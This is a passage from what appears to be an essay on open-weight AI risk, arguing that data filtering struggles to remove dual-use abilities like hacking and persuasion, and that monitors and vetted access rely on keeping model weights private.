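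Filtering looks least promising for these harms. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, and gives offensive hacking and defensive security as its example. A programmer has to understand a flaw to repair it. Roland and colleagues did isolate a cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the model predicted text on the subject, not whether it could break into anything. They accept that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap this much.

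Disinformation is harder still, because a model that can write persuasive prose can write persuasive lies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Weapons biology fits the first category fairly well, while fraud and propaganda do not.

This leaves monitors and vetted access, which both depend on the company keeping its model's weights private. A security firm could get a version that finds flaws in its clients' software, while the public version refuses the same request. Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic and OpenAI tried to do by reporting the weaknesses they had found in cryptography before anyone else could exploit them. The head start ends once a comparable model is available for download, and defenders are then protected only by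 the repairs they have made.
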